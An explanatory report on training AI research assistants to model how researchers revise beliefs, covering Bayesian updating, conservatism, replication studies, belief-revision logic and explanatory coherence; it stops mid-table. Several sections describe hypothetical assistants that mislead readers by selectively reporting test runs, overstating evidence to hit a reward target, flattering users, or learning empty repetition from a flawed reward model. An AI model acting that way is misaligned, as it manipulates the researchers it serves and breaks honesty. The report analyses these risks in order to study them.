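# Training AI Research Assistants on Models of How People Revise Their Beliefs

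## What it means to train an assistant on belief revision

An AI research assistant is a system, usually built on a large language model, that finds results for a researcher, explains them and suggests what to try next. One proposal is to train such an assistant on belief revision, meaning any change in what a person believes, from a small shift in confidence to a change in the concepts they think with. The assistant would learn to forecast what a researcher will believe after reading a given result, argument or explanation, and would use the forecast to help decide what to tell them. The idea draws on probability theory, cognitive science and machine learning. Only parts of it exist as working systems.

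Suppose a researcher gives probability 0.3 to the claim that a new drug acts through a certain biochemical pathway, pathway A. The assistant has covered more of the literature than the researcher has time for, and must choose what to show them. One candidate is a laboratory test that came out positive. The test has a 0.8 probability of a positive result if the claim is true, and 0.2 if it is false. Picture a hundred claims like this one. Thirty are true, and 24 of those test positive; seventy are false, and 14 of those test positive too. Of the 38 positives, 24 belong to true claims, or 63%. That calculation is Bayes' rule:

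0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The 0.3 is the researcher's prior, their degree of belief before seeing the evidence, and the 0.63 is their posterior, their degree of belief after seeing it.

The same calculation is easier in odds. A probability of 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, here 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 12 to 7, which is a probability of 0.63 again. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, and lowers the researcher's probability to about 0.10. This form separates the evidence (the ratio) from the person's starting belief (the prior). A colleague who starts at 0.7 and reads the same positive result uses the same ratio and ends at 0.90.

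Suppose the assistant has five independent runs of the test, two positive and three negative. Together they multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × ¼ × ¼ × ¼ = ¼, so a researcher who sees all five ends at 0.10. A researcher who sees only the two positive runs, and takes them for the whole record, ends at 0.87, even though everything the assistant reported is true. Telling the researcher how the assistant chose the runs would undo much of this effect. A researcher who knew that there were five runs, and that the assistant shows two positives whenever it has at least two, should end at about 0.62.

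OpenAI studied a toy version of this problem in its work on debate between AI systems. Two debaters took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge who could not see the rest. One debater revealed pixels that made a 5 look like a 6, and the other responded with pixels that a 6 would rarely have. After six pixels, the judge correctly identified the 5. A researcher with one assistant has no second debater to reveal evidence that the first left out.

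### How training works

A model of this kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into probabilities for the possible outputs. Developers train it to predict by giving it cases with known outcomes. After each case, an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the actual outcome would have received a higher probability. A belief model predicts what a person will believe after a given message, so each case consists of the person's prior belief, the message and the belief they reported afterwards. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested language models on this task by prompting them, without training them on it. Each model received a statement, a person's initial agreement with it from 0 to 100 and the person's full conversation with an AI assistant, and had to predict the person's final rating as a single number.

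Predictions can be checked against known answers, but advice mostly can't, so developers often use a reward model instead, which they train to predict the score that a person or a rule would give to an output. In reinforcement learning, the system produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *MUSE* (2026) built simulated users for testing chatbots this way, first training a reward model for realistic behaviour and then optimising a simulated user against it.

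Training responds only to the score, including any mistakes in it. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found such a mistake in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They compared simulated readers, which are belief models that stand in for people, by testing six persuaders on each. One persuader only repeated that the proposition was true, or that it was false. It ranked second when an ordinary language model played the reader, ahead of most of the leading commercial models, but last when the reader was one that Moore and colleagues had built from explicitly linked probabilities. They trained no persuader on either reader, but reinforcement learning against the first would probably have taught a persuader to use empty repetition.

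### Three targets that are easy to confuse

A training target is the quantity a system learns to predict or increase. For this assistant, it could be the accuracy of its predictions about what the researcher will believe, the researcher's acceptance of the claim, or the truth of the researcher's final belief. The five test runs distinguish between these targets.

A purely predictive model succeeds if it forecasts 0.87 after the two positive runs and 0.10 after all five, but these forecasts give no reason to send one message over the other. In *AI safety via market making*, a proposal without experiments, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger tried to make prediction more useful. One model predicts what a person will finally think about a question, and a second model looks for the argument that would move the person furthest from that prediction. The rounds repeat until the predictions stop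 changing. The developers then discard the second model and use the first to forecast what the person would believe after hearing everything relevant. In the drug case, training would reward the second model for bringing up the three missing negatives. The first reader to comment on the proposal worried that a person who has stopped changing their mind may still be wrong. Hubinger acknowledged that people might find some false arguments more convincing than true ones.

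An acceptance reward scores the assistant on whether people agree with, like or act on what it tells them. If the reward measures agreement with the claim about pathway A, the assistant scores highest by reporting the two positive runs. If it measures the researcher's rating of the answer, the assistant may well score higher by assuring someone who starts at 0.3 that their doubts are sound. That is sycophancy, a model's tendency to confirm what the user already believes. The scores also depend on the method of collecting them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argued that different ways of asking a question interact differently with people's biases, and so produce better or worse answers to learn from.

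An assistant that predicts people's beliefs accurately can still be used to persuade them. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a persuasive agent that infers the listener's current belief from the dialogue. Its developers graded those inferences for correctness, as one would for any belief model.

An accuracy reward scores the assistant on how closely the reader's resulting belief matches the truth. This works well when the assistant shares the researcher's 0.3 prior and has only the five runs as evidence. The assistant should then hold 0.10 itself, and under a suitable scoring rule it maximizes its expected reward by leaving the researcher at 0.10 too, which it can do by showing all five runs. The reward can favor selective reporting if the assistant also has strong grounds for thinking the claim false but cannot put them into words. Showing only the three negative runs would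 take the researcher below 0.01, which is closer to the truth and gets a higher reward, but leaves the researcher with a wrong picture of the test record.

So an accuracy reward specifies what the researcher should end up believing, but not how the assistant should bring that belief about. Faithful advice must also convey what the assistant's evidence supports, and the assistant must choose what to include in a way it could disclose to the researcher. Whether a one-sided selection of evidence to support a true conclusion counts as manipulation depends on definitions that are still disputed. The central question about training on belief revision is which of these targets, alone or in combination, produces faithful advice.

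### Why anyone wants an assistant to model its reader

There is now a real case of an assistant with grounds it cannot convey. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. No paper for human readers came with it. According to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a written version would have run to some 60,000 pages.

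A mathematician can move to near certainty on such a certificate and learn almost nothing about why the theorem holds. Many mathematicians object to this. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, quotes a declaration in which almost five thousand of them call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Their complaint also shows how little a single probability captures. They want something closer to model integration, which means fitting a new explanation into one's picture of a subject so that it changes further predictions, and sometimes to conceptual change, which alters the concepts themselves.

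In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue that what people can learn from an explanation depends on what they already know. A model with every incentive to explain but no information about its user has to guess what the user is missing, and relies on "luck or verbosity". A good teacher instead finds material just beyond what the student can manage alone. Their main example is a chess program that works out which ideas a grandmaster already knows, then sets puzzles leading up to one that no human has had. This is a position paper and its examples are all hypothetical. Kim and colleagues also warn that the approach suits cooperative models better than deceptive ones.

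The fullest statement of the case is an older paper, *Building machines that learn and think with people*, in which Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argued that AI systems should become "thought partners" rather than the tools they have been so far. A thought partner should understand the person, including their goals, their false beliefs and their limits of time and attention. The person should be able to understand the partner, and the two should share an accurate picture of the world they are working on. Collins and colleagues doubted that more data and more human feedback would reliably produce these properties, since the language models of the time imitated human behaviour without robustly simulating human thought. They proposed building the properties in directly, using explicit models of the person and the world that update by Bayes' rule. They treated people as roughly rational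 within their limits, and acknowledged that some cognitive scientists reject parts of this picture.

Some of Collins and colleagues' examples are running programs. WatChat explains to programmers why a piece of code gave a surprising result. It infers which mistaken idea of the language would have made the result surprising, then writes an explanation that addresses that mistake. Given a request to prepare the vegetables while someone else kneads dough, the planning assistant CLIPS infers that the shared goal is probably pizza. A third system uses the same methods for storytelling, choosing the events of an animation, including plot twists, to steer a simulated viewer's inferences. A plot twist works by first leading the audience to a false belief, so planning one requires the same kind of model of the audience as correcting a misconception. Collins and colleagues make this point in their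 section on risks, where they call models of humans "inherently dual-use".

*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study inside a large technology company, provides some evidence of demand. Participants wanted AI to be a "proactive thought partner" rather than a "literal executor", partly because people often start a project without a clear picture of what they want. These participants were early adopters with free access to AI, so the study is weak evidence of what researchers in general want.

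A reader of both papers might be less sure that the model of the person has to be explicit than that the assistant should have one, because Kim and colleagues accept a model that stays implicit in the conversation.

Collins and colleagues want the assistant's model of how people revise their beliefs to be written out explicitly. A comparison by Moore and colleagues modestly supports this approach. Another language model, acting as judge, scored their simulated reader with an explicit model at 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for an ordinary language model in the same role. However, the two simulated readers were nearly level at reproducing the belief changes of particular people.

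### Which pieces exist

Some existing models predict what people will do or say. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review, describes Centaur, a model trained on a large collection of human choices in psychology experiments. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) compares rewards for training simulated users by reinforcement learning, including the probability that the simulator assigned to what the real user wrote next. These systems predict choices and words, which are evidence about beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

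The record on beliefs themselves is weaker. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to reproduce how 391 people changed their views after reading three online comments on a topic. When given each person's actual starting view, five of the six models showed no systematic bias in either direction, though their errors on individuals varied widely. Without it, all six failed, and details of age, education or personality did not compensate. An assistant would therefore have to ask people for their starting views, which serve as the prior in Bayes' rule.

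*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to training with an accuracy reward. Band and colleagues trained a small language model to write paragraphs that stated confidence levels, such as a 60% chance of one diagnosis. A simulated reader used each paragraph to answer a related question, and the reward rose with the probability this reader gave to the correct answer. Human readers of the finished model's paragraphs also made better-calibrated forecasts than readers of a model trained for factual correctness alone. Their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. But Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew. That suited their purpose, but it means the experiment measures what a text conveys to readers who set their prior beliefs aside, not how it changes those beliefs.

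Two other projects leave out the reader's beliefs. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to be correct and to state its own confidence accurately, regardless of what anyone else comes to believe. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) uses market making with language models as the traders. Their arguments move a shared probability, whereas in Hubinger's version the arguments moved a person's belief. None of these projects combines an accuracy reward with a belief model that starts from a researcher's own prior, and none tests such an assistant with working scientists.

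## How people, and scientists in particular, change their confidence

Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared how people revise their beliefs with Bayes' rule. People usually change their confidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount, so a model of a researcher's beliefs needs more than the researcher's prior and the strength of the evidence. The errors are regular enough for a model to learn. The clearest evidence comes from cases where a person keeps the same claim and concepts and changes only their confidence in the claim.

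### How far people move

The classic experiment uses two bags of poker chips. One holds 700 red and 300 blue chips, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and asks how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag. Eight of the chips are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so drawing four more reds than blues raises the odds from even to about 30 to 1, a probability of 0.97. Most people answer between 0.7 and 0.8.

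The psychologist Ward Edwards called this shortfall conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968, online 2013), he wrote that it takes between two and five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should. An answer of 0.75 fits that range. It means odds of 3 to 1, which a Bayesian would reach with a surplus of about 1.3 reds, roughly a third of the actual surplus of four.

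A simple formula captures the pattern:

log posterior odds = α × log likelihood ratio + β × log prior odds

Here α is the weight a person gives to the evidence and β the weight they give to their prior. Bayes' rule sets both to 1. *The Bayesian brain*, a textbook chapter from Samuel Gershman's laboratory, reports a meta-analysis in which both were below 1, though β was close enough to 1 to treat as 1. By Bayes' rule, the researcher who starts at 0.3 on pathway A and sees one positive test, with its likelihood ratio of 4, would end at 0.63. If their α is 0.5, the ratio counts as its square root, 2, and they end at 0.46.

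No single value of α fits all evidence, though. Earlier experiments that gave people a single draw had never used evidence weaker than a 60/40 split. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, included much weaker evidence in a version with 500 people and two decks of cards. People underreacted as usual when the split was two to one or stronger. Below 60/40 they overreacted, and they treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. Augenblick and colleagues think that people know which way a piece of evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they guess a moderate strength. Consistent with this, the distortion was larger in people who had less practice at the task or felt less sure of their answers. Phillips and Edwards (1966) had found an early hint of this pattern in *Conservatism in a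 simple probability inference task*, where conservatism shrank as each observation became less informative.

The same pattern turns up outside the card task. Basketball fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter of a hypothetical game and underreacted to one in the fourth, when it matters more. Augenblick and colleagues also studied sports betting and stock options. Because the correct probability at each moment in a market is unknown, the researchers relied on the fact that, on average, the squared changes in a Bayesian's probability p add up to the fall in their uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). In the drug test example, the researcher's uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the test lowers it by an average of 0.067, which is also the average squared change in belief. Market beliefs moved more than a Bayesian's would when the outcome was far off and the news was weak. Close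 to the end, they moved no more than they should, and often less. A builder could run the same check on a series of beliefs that researchers report, without knowing which claims were true.

Researchers have not settled why people underreact to strong evidence. Edwards thought that people understand each chip but fail to add up the evidence from several. That can't fully explain it, because people in the card task underreacted to a single strong card. *The Bayesian brain* instead argues that if moving a belief away from the prior takes mental effort, the best policy for a limited mind is Bayes' rule with an α below 1. But this derivation gives an α below 1 however strong the evidence is, so it does not explain why people overreact to weak evidence.

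Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, suggested that participants don't fully trust the experimenter. They had some reason for doubt, because in many of the classic studies the draws were not random and the experimenter could feel for a chip of the desired color. Corner and colleagues distinguish the evidence from the report of it, which has its own error rate. Suppose an assistant tells the researcher that the drug test came out positive, and the researcher thinks such reports are right nine times in ten, whatever the result. A positive report then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the claim is true, and 0.26 if it is false. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 2.8, and the researcher's confidence should rise only to 0.55. A report this reliable can multiply the odds by at most nine, however good the test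 is.

*Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* measured both errors in the same people in three experiments. Each error varied widely from person to person, with no systematic relationship between the two, so a belief model probably has to estimate α and β separately for each person. The direction of the error can also depend on the question. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), people given the same information underreacted when judging the underlying state and overreacted when forecasting the next outcome. A researcher might therefore change their confidence too little about whether the drug acts through pathway A and too much about whether the next test will be positive. The theoretical model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction in complex environments, and research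 is surely complex, unlike a task with bags of chips.

### The order of evidence and the search for it

The order in which people see evidence affects their final confidence, although it makes no difference under Bayes' rule, which only multiplies ratios together. In the best-known account, *Order effects in belief updating* (1992), Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed that supporting evidence closes part of the distance between a person's belief and 1, and opposing evidence closes part of the distance to 0. If someone at 0.5 reads one result of each kind, each strong enough to close half the distance, the later result has more influence on their final belief. If the supporting result comes first, their belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.38. If the opposing result comes first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.63.

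Hogarth and Einhorn expected this recency effect when people give a new judgment after each item in a short series. When people judge only once, after a series of simple items, their model predicts that the earliest items have more influence. On these numbers, an assistant could shift a reader's judgment by a quarter of the scale just by changing the order in which it reports results, and a belief model that ignores order would miss this shift.

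In these experiments the evidence just arrives, whereas researchers mostly choose what to look for. Peter Wason's 1960 study, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, is the classic demonstration of how people choose. Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing triples of their own, each of which Wason marked as fitting or not. People tended to guess something like "even numbers going up by two", try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear yes each time, and announce their rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 participants got it right without first announcing a wrong one. (Psychologists still use the task, lately with chatbots in it.)

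Wason took this as a failure to look for disconfirming evidence. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha disagreed in *Confirmation, disconfirmation, and information in hypothesis testing* (1987). They argued that people use a positive test strategy, which means testing cases that the hypothesis says should work. The strategy fails in Wason's task because the guessed rule lies inside the true one, so every positive test gets a yes. In other settings it can be the quickest way to expose a wrong hypothesis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 compounds are active, and a chemist's hypothesis picks out 50 compounds, of which 40 are active. Testing a compound that the hypothesis picks out exposes an error one time in five. Testing one that it rules out exposes an error about one time in a hundred, because only 10 of those 950 compounds are active. A researcher who keeps asking an assistant for cases where the theory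 should hold may therefore be searching sensibly, and a belief model shouldn't treat that habit as stubbornness.

### What psychologists did with replications

McDiarmid (2021) followed 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students upwards, for the doctoral thesis *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*. Each read summaries of three published findings in social psychology that other teams were attempting to replicate. They estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, meaning a difference between groups of more than a tenth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen group also read the replication plans and forecast what they would believe after each of six possible results. A year to eighteen months later, both groups read real replication results and made their estimates again.

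McDiarmid calculated what each psychologist should have concluded by turning their first answers into a bell curve over possible effect sizes, then averaging that curve with the replication's result, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. Someone who guessed an effect of 0.25 and was 85% sure it was more than trivial should drop to 27% after a replication that found 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05.

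| Average probability that the effect is real | Before | Own forecast | After | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the replication should lower confidence | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| When the replication should raise confidence | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

These changes in confidence are substantial but much smaller than the model's. In terms of odds, the psychologists gave the replications a bit under half of their proper weight when confidence should have fallen, and about a fifth when it should have risen. These are rough estimates from group averages, but they fall within the range Edwards gave for poker chips.

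The psychologists predicted their falls in confidence quite well but underestimated the rises. They expected their confidence to reach 70%, and it reached 80%. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021), a report on the journal version from a co-author's university, describes them as good at predicting their own changes, which fits the falls better than the rises. A builder who saves effort by asking researchers how they would react to a result should expect them to underestimate how much a favorable one would raise their confidence.

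Personal investment had only a small effect once starting confidence was taken into account. McDiarmid asked the psychologists how much they wanted each finding to hold up. When the replication went against a finding, those who were more invested in it lowered their confidence more, largely because they had started higher. Among those who started equally confident, the more invested ended about two percentage points higher for each step on a five-point scale of investment. Psychologists who had been confident in a finding did not clearly become more critical of a replication's methods after seeing an unwelcome result. Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Can scientists change their minds?*, concluded that personal investment does not undermine updating. McDiarmid cautions that the psychologists may well have guessed that the study was about updating and tried to look open-minded.

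If that finding holds, a belief model needs a researcher's prior much more than a measure of their loyalties. In *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, Eidels (2023) suggests that future AI tools could estimate the prior by counting a researcher's papers for and against a theory. Eidels calls such an index crude, and it would give no information about people who haven't published on the question.

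### Is the shortfall a mistake?

The Bayesian model in McDiarmid's study assumes that the replication is a completely reliable test of the original effect, and a real reader may have reasons to doubt that. The replicators may have changed something important, or run the study on people for whom the effect was never likely to appear. Suppose a psychologist, having seen the results, thinks there is a 40% chance that the replication has no bearing on the original effect. Their confidence should then be 0.4 × 63 + 0.6 × 5, or about 28%. The psychologists' actual confidence fell to about that level, so the falls could be entirely rational.

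The rises are harder to defend this way. Justifying them would require about a 60% chance that the replication has no bearing, and the usual complaint, that the replicators botched the procedure, is weak when the replication found the effect.

McDiarmid tested the objection by keeping only the cases in which a psychologist had given the replication top marks, both for quality and for closeness to the original. These psychologists ended at 17% confidence when it should have fallen, compared with 4% under the model, and at 83% when it should have risen, compared with 98%. Distrust may therefore explain a fair part of why their confidence fell too little, but rather little of why it rose too little. The test is not decisive, because top marks on a three-point scale are not the same as complete trust, and McDiarmid acknowledges that he did not measure every doubt a reader might have.

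### Counting significant results

Researchers often face several studies that disagree. Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) presented such a case to 505 researchers and editors in 2014 and 1,334 researchers in 2022, in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* Participants started with 50% confidence in a theory and saw the results of four new experiments testing it, of which zero to four were statistically significant. The 2022 survey stated that each experiment had a 0.5 probability of a significant result if the theory was true, and a 0.05 probability if there was no effect (the usual significance level).

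Two successes out of four are strong evidence for the theory. Each significant result multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, while each nonsignificant one only about halves them (0.5 / 0.95). Together, the four results multiply the odds by about 28, which turns even odds into a probability of 97%. The researchers' average answer was 49% in 2014 and 47% in 2022.

van den Akker and colleagues compared each person's answers with four possible rules. The table shows the belief that each rule gives, and the share of participants whose answers it fitted best.

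| Rule | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Share, 2014 | Share, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, with the 2022 figures | 7% | 59% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | 2% | 2% |
| Average the 50% prior with the share of significant results | 25% | 38% | 50% | 63% | 75% | 29% | 32% |
| Believe in proportion to the significant results | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 30% | 24% |
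| Go with the majority of results | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 3% | 6% |
| Average answer in 2022 | 24% | 34% | 47% | 61% | 71% | | |

The remaining participants fitted no rule (19% in 2014 and 11% in 2022) or gave answers that did not rise steadily with the number of successes (18% and 25%). The shares depend on how strictly participants are classified. When van den Akker and colleagues required one rule to be clearly better supported than the others, 19% and 22% of participants still counted as averaging, the share believing in proportion fell to 13% and 3%, and nearly half of all participants went unclassified.

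Averaging makes people's confidence vary too little with the results, and whether it ends up too high or too low depends on the experiments. If each experiment had a 0.8 probability of detecting a true effect, a single success in four should leave only about 1% confidence in the theory, because a true theory would nearly always produce more successes. An answer of 34% is then far too high.

Distrust could also produce similar numbers. Suppose a reader suspects that researchers massage their analyses (*p*-hacking), so that a false theory yields a significant result 30% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives 21%, 38%, 59%, 77% and 89% across the five cases, much closer to the researchers' answers. But only a little over a third of the 2022 participants reported having *p*-hacking in mind. Those who did were less confident in the theory, as they should be. Telling participants that the experiments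 were preregistered, with the analysis fixed in advance, made no difference to their beliefs. Participants' own accounts of their strategy also agreed fairly well with the rules that van den Akker and colleagues assigned them. Averaging therefore seems to describe most of the classified researchers better, though a belief model should keep distrust as a possible explanation.

### When the source is an AI

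When an AI assistant reports evidence, the reader has to judge the assistant's reliability as well as the evidence. Experiments so far suggest that labeling a message as AI-written has little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Some participants were told that an AI wrote the messages, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by about ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect.

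Experts may respond differently to advice from algorithms. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Neither study asked scientists about claims in their own field. A builder would have to measure scientists' trust in AI assistants directly, and keep measuring it, because it should change as the assistants do.

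### Copying people or correcting them

If the only goal is to forecast how people will change their confidence, the builder should copy the way people actually update. A model that assumed Bayes' rule would have mispredicted the confidence of the psychologists in McDiarmid's study by 23 percentage points when it fell and 17 when it rose.

Using the forecast to decide what to tell someone can give the assistant a reason to mislead them. The conservative researcher in the earlier example ends at 0.46 after a positive test that warrants 0.63. If training rewards the assistant for bringing this reader to 0.63, and its belief model is accurate, it can get more reward by overstating the evidence. Reporting one positive run as two would bring the researcher to exactly 0.63. An assistant that models the reader as Bayesian has no such incentive, because it predicts that a plain report is enough. The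 reader then stays at 0.46, and nothing in the training corrects the gap.

The assistant could close the gap honestly by saying that the result should multiply the odds by four, or by working through the calculation. Corner and colleagues describe an experiment by Lola Lopes in which people came closer to Bayes' rule after they were told to decide first which way the evidence pointed, and then how strongly. It is unclear whether working scientists would accept that sort of coaching from an AI.

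Some of the gap may not need closing. If the researcher stops at 0.46 because they doubt the report, pushing them to 0.63 overrides a judgment they were entitled to make. Doubt and poor arithmetic can produce much the same fitted α. It is probably best to forecast with a model of how people do update, set the goal with a model of how they should, and ask readers separately how far they trust the source.

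## How explanations and new concepts change beliefs

Two researchers can hold the same degree of belief in a claim but understand it very differently. Suppose both assign a probability of 0.9 to the claim that a drug acts through pathway A. One has seen a string of positive tests. The other has also learned that the drug blocks an enzyme at the start of the pathway. The second researcher can therefore predict that the drug will do nothing in cells without the enzyme, and that adding the enzyme's product will cancel the drug's effect. A belief model that tracked only the probability would not distinguish between the two researchers.

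Asking the two for more probabilities helps somewhat, because they would give different answers about the cells and the product. But someone has to think of those questions first, and a person with no concept of an enzyme, or a mistaken one, can't answer a question about enzymes as it was intended.

### Changing as little as possible

Logicians have worked out how a whole set of beliefs should change when new information contradicts it. The standard theory comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985, online 2014), in *On the logic of theory change*, and goes by their initials, AGM. It leaves out degrees of belief, so a person either accepts a sentence or doesn't. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, use an example much like this one:

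- People who are worried have insomnia.
- Charlie is worried.
- Charlie does not have insomnia.

Anyone who believes the first two sentences and then learns the third has to give up a belief. In AGM, the person first removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply that Charlie has insomnia, then adds the belief that Charlie does not. In symbols, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where K is the set of beliefs, p is the new one, ¬p is its denial, ÷ stands for removal and + for addition.

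People should give up as few beliefs as possible. In this example, they can drop either the rule about worried people or the belief that Charlie is worried, and logic alone does not decide which. Gärdenfors later proposed that people should give up the beliefs that explain least. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised 2026), this generally means keeping laws of nature and giving up single facts. If the person in the example also believes that Diana is worried, they would lose their reason to think she sleeps badly by dropping the rule, but not by dropping the belief about Charlie.

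The most disputed part of AGM is recovery, the requirement that someone who removes a belief and later adds it back should regain everything they believed before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, finds out that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then tells the reader that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery would require the reader to believe in the son and the daughter again, although the only evidence for either came from the novel. The reader's reason for dropping the belief matters here, but AGM does not record it.

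AGM also treats people as perfect logicians, who already accept everything that follows from their beliefs. Such people would learn nothing from an explanation built entirely from facts they already accept, but real researchers learn a good deal from these explanations.

### What people change when they have an explanation

*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on contradictions like the one about Charlie. In the first, 62 people worked through nine everyday problems. In one problem, they read that people with a fever have a high temperature and that Maria had a fever. They then learned for certain that Maria did not have a high temperature, and had to explain why. Vasileiou and colleagues coded an answer like "Maria had taken medicine to bring it down" as changing the rule, because fever no longer guarantees a high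 temperature. They coded "perhaps Maria had no fever" as changing the fact. They counted changes to rules as larger than the minimum because a rule carries more information than a single fact.

In the second experiment, 60 new people received a ready-made explanation from a source they were told to trust, and said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. The third experiment, with another 60 people, replaced each general rule with several specific cases.

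| Experiment | What counted as more than the minimum | Share of classified answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1: people explain the contradiction | Changing a rule | 416 of 499 (83.37%) |
| 2: people receive an explanation | Changing a rule, or more than two statements | 413 of 483 (85.51%) |
| 3: people receive an explanation, with specific cases | Changing more statements than consistency requires | 317 of 472 (67.16%) |

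The first two results are weaker evidence against minimal change than they seem. The classical theory for sets of beliefs like these treats dropping the rule and dropping the fact as equally acceptable, as Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge. Many people also probably didn't drop the rule, since they could add an exception for people who have taken medicine and leave the rule nearly as useful as before. In the second experiment, every explanation described an exception to a rule, so people who trusted the explanation had little reason to question the fact. The rules were also everyday generalizations that plainly have exceptions, so people may have defended them much less strongly than a physicist would defend a conservation law.

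The third experiment is more informative. In one problem, people read that orange juice and cola each give Tom and Sarah energy if the drinks contain sugar, which they do. Then they learned that the orange juice gave Tom no energy, with the explanation that sugary drinks may not give energy to people with metabolic disorders. Changing only the statement about Tom and orange juice would restore consistency. But if Tom has such a disorder, cola probably won't give him energy either, so a sensible reader would also change the statement about Tom and cola. People made 2.14 changes on average in problems of this type. The average doesn't show whether they changed those two statements, but revising the belief about cola would be model integration on a very small scale, because the explanation for the orange juice result would also change a prediction about cola.

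To predict which other beliefs will change, a belief model needs both the fact that Tom's orange juice failed and the explanation for it. An assistant that chooses the explanation therefore influences which beliefs the reader keeps, even when the surprising fact is beyond dispute.

### Weighing explanations against each other

The philosopher Paul Thagard developed a theory of how people choose between rival explanations. According to the theory, as described in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997), a hypothesis coheres with the facts it explains and with other hypotheses that help it explain them. The more assumptions an explanation needs, the weaker this coherence is. Similar explanations of similar facts support each other, while contradictory hypotheses, and most rival explanations of the same fact, count against each other. Observations have some credibility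 of their own, but people can still reject them. How acceptable a hypothesis is depends on how well it fits with everything else.

Thagard built these principles into a program called ECHO, which is simple enough to run by hand. Suppose pathway A explains three results about the drug, and its rival, pathway B, explains only the third. Each of these five propositions gets an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted), starting at 0. A link of weight 0.04 joins each hypothesis to each result it explains, and a link of weight −0.06 joins the two rivals. Each result also has a link of weight 0.04 to an evidence unit, whose activation is always 1. These are Thagard's standard settings.

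In every round, each proposition adds up its input, which is the activation of each neighbor times the weight of the link. Its activation then shrinks by 5% and moves toward 1 if the input is positive, or toward −1 if it is negative:

new activation = 0.95 × old + input × (1 − old), if the input is positive

new activation = 0.95 × old + input × (old + 1), if the input is negative

In round 1 only the evidence unit is active, so each result's activation rises to 0.04. In round 2 the results begin to activate the hypotheses. Pathway A receives 3 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0048, and pathway B receives a third of that. From then on, the competing hypotheses also lower each other's activation.

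| Round | Results 1 and 2 | Result 3 | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
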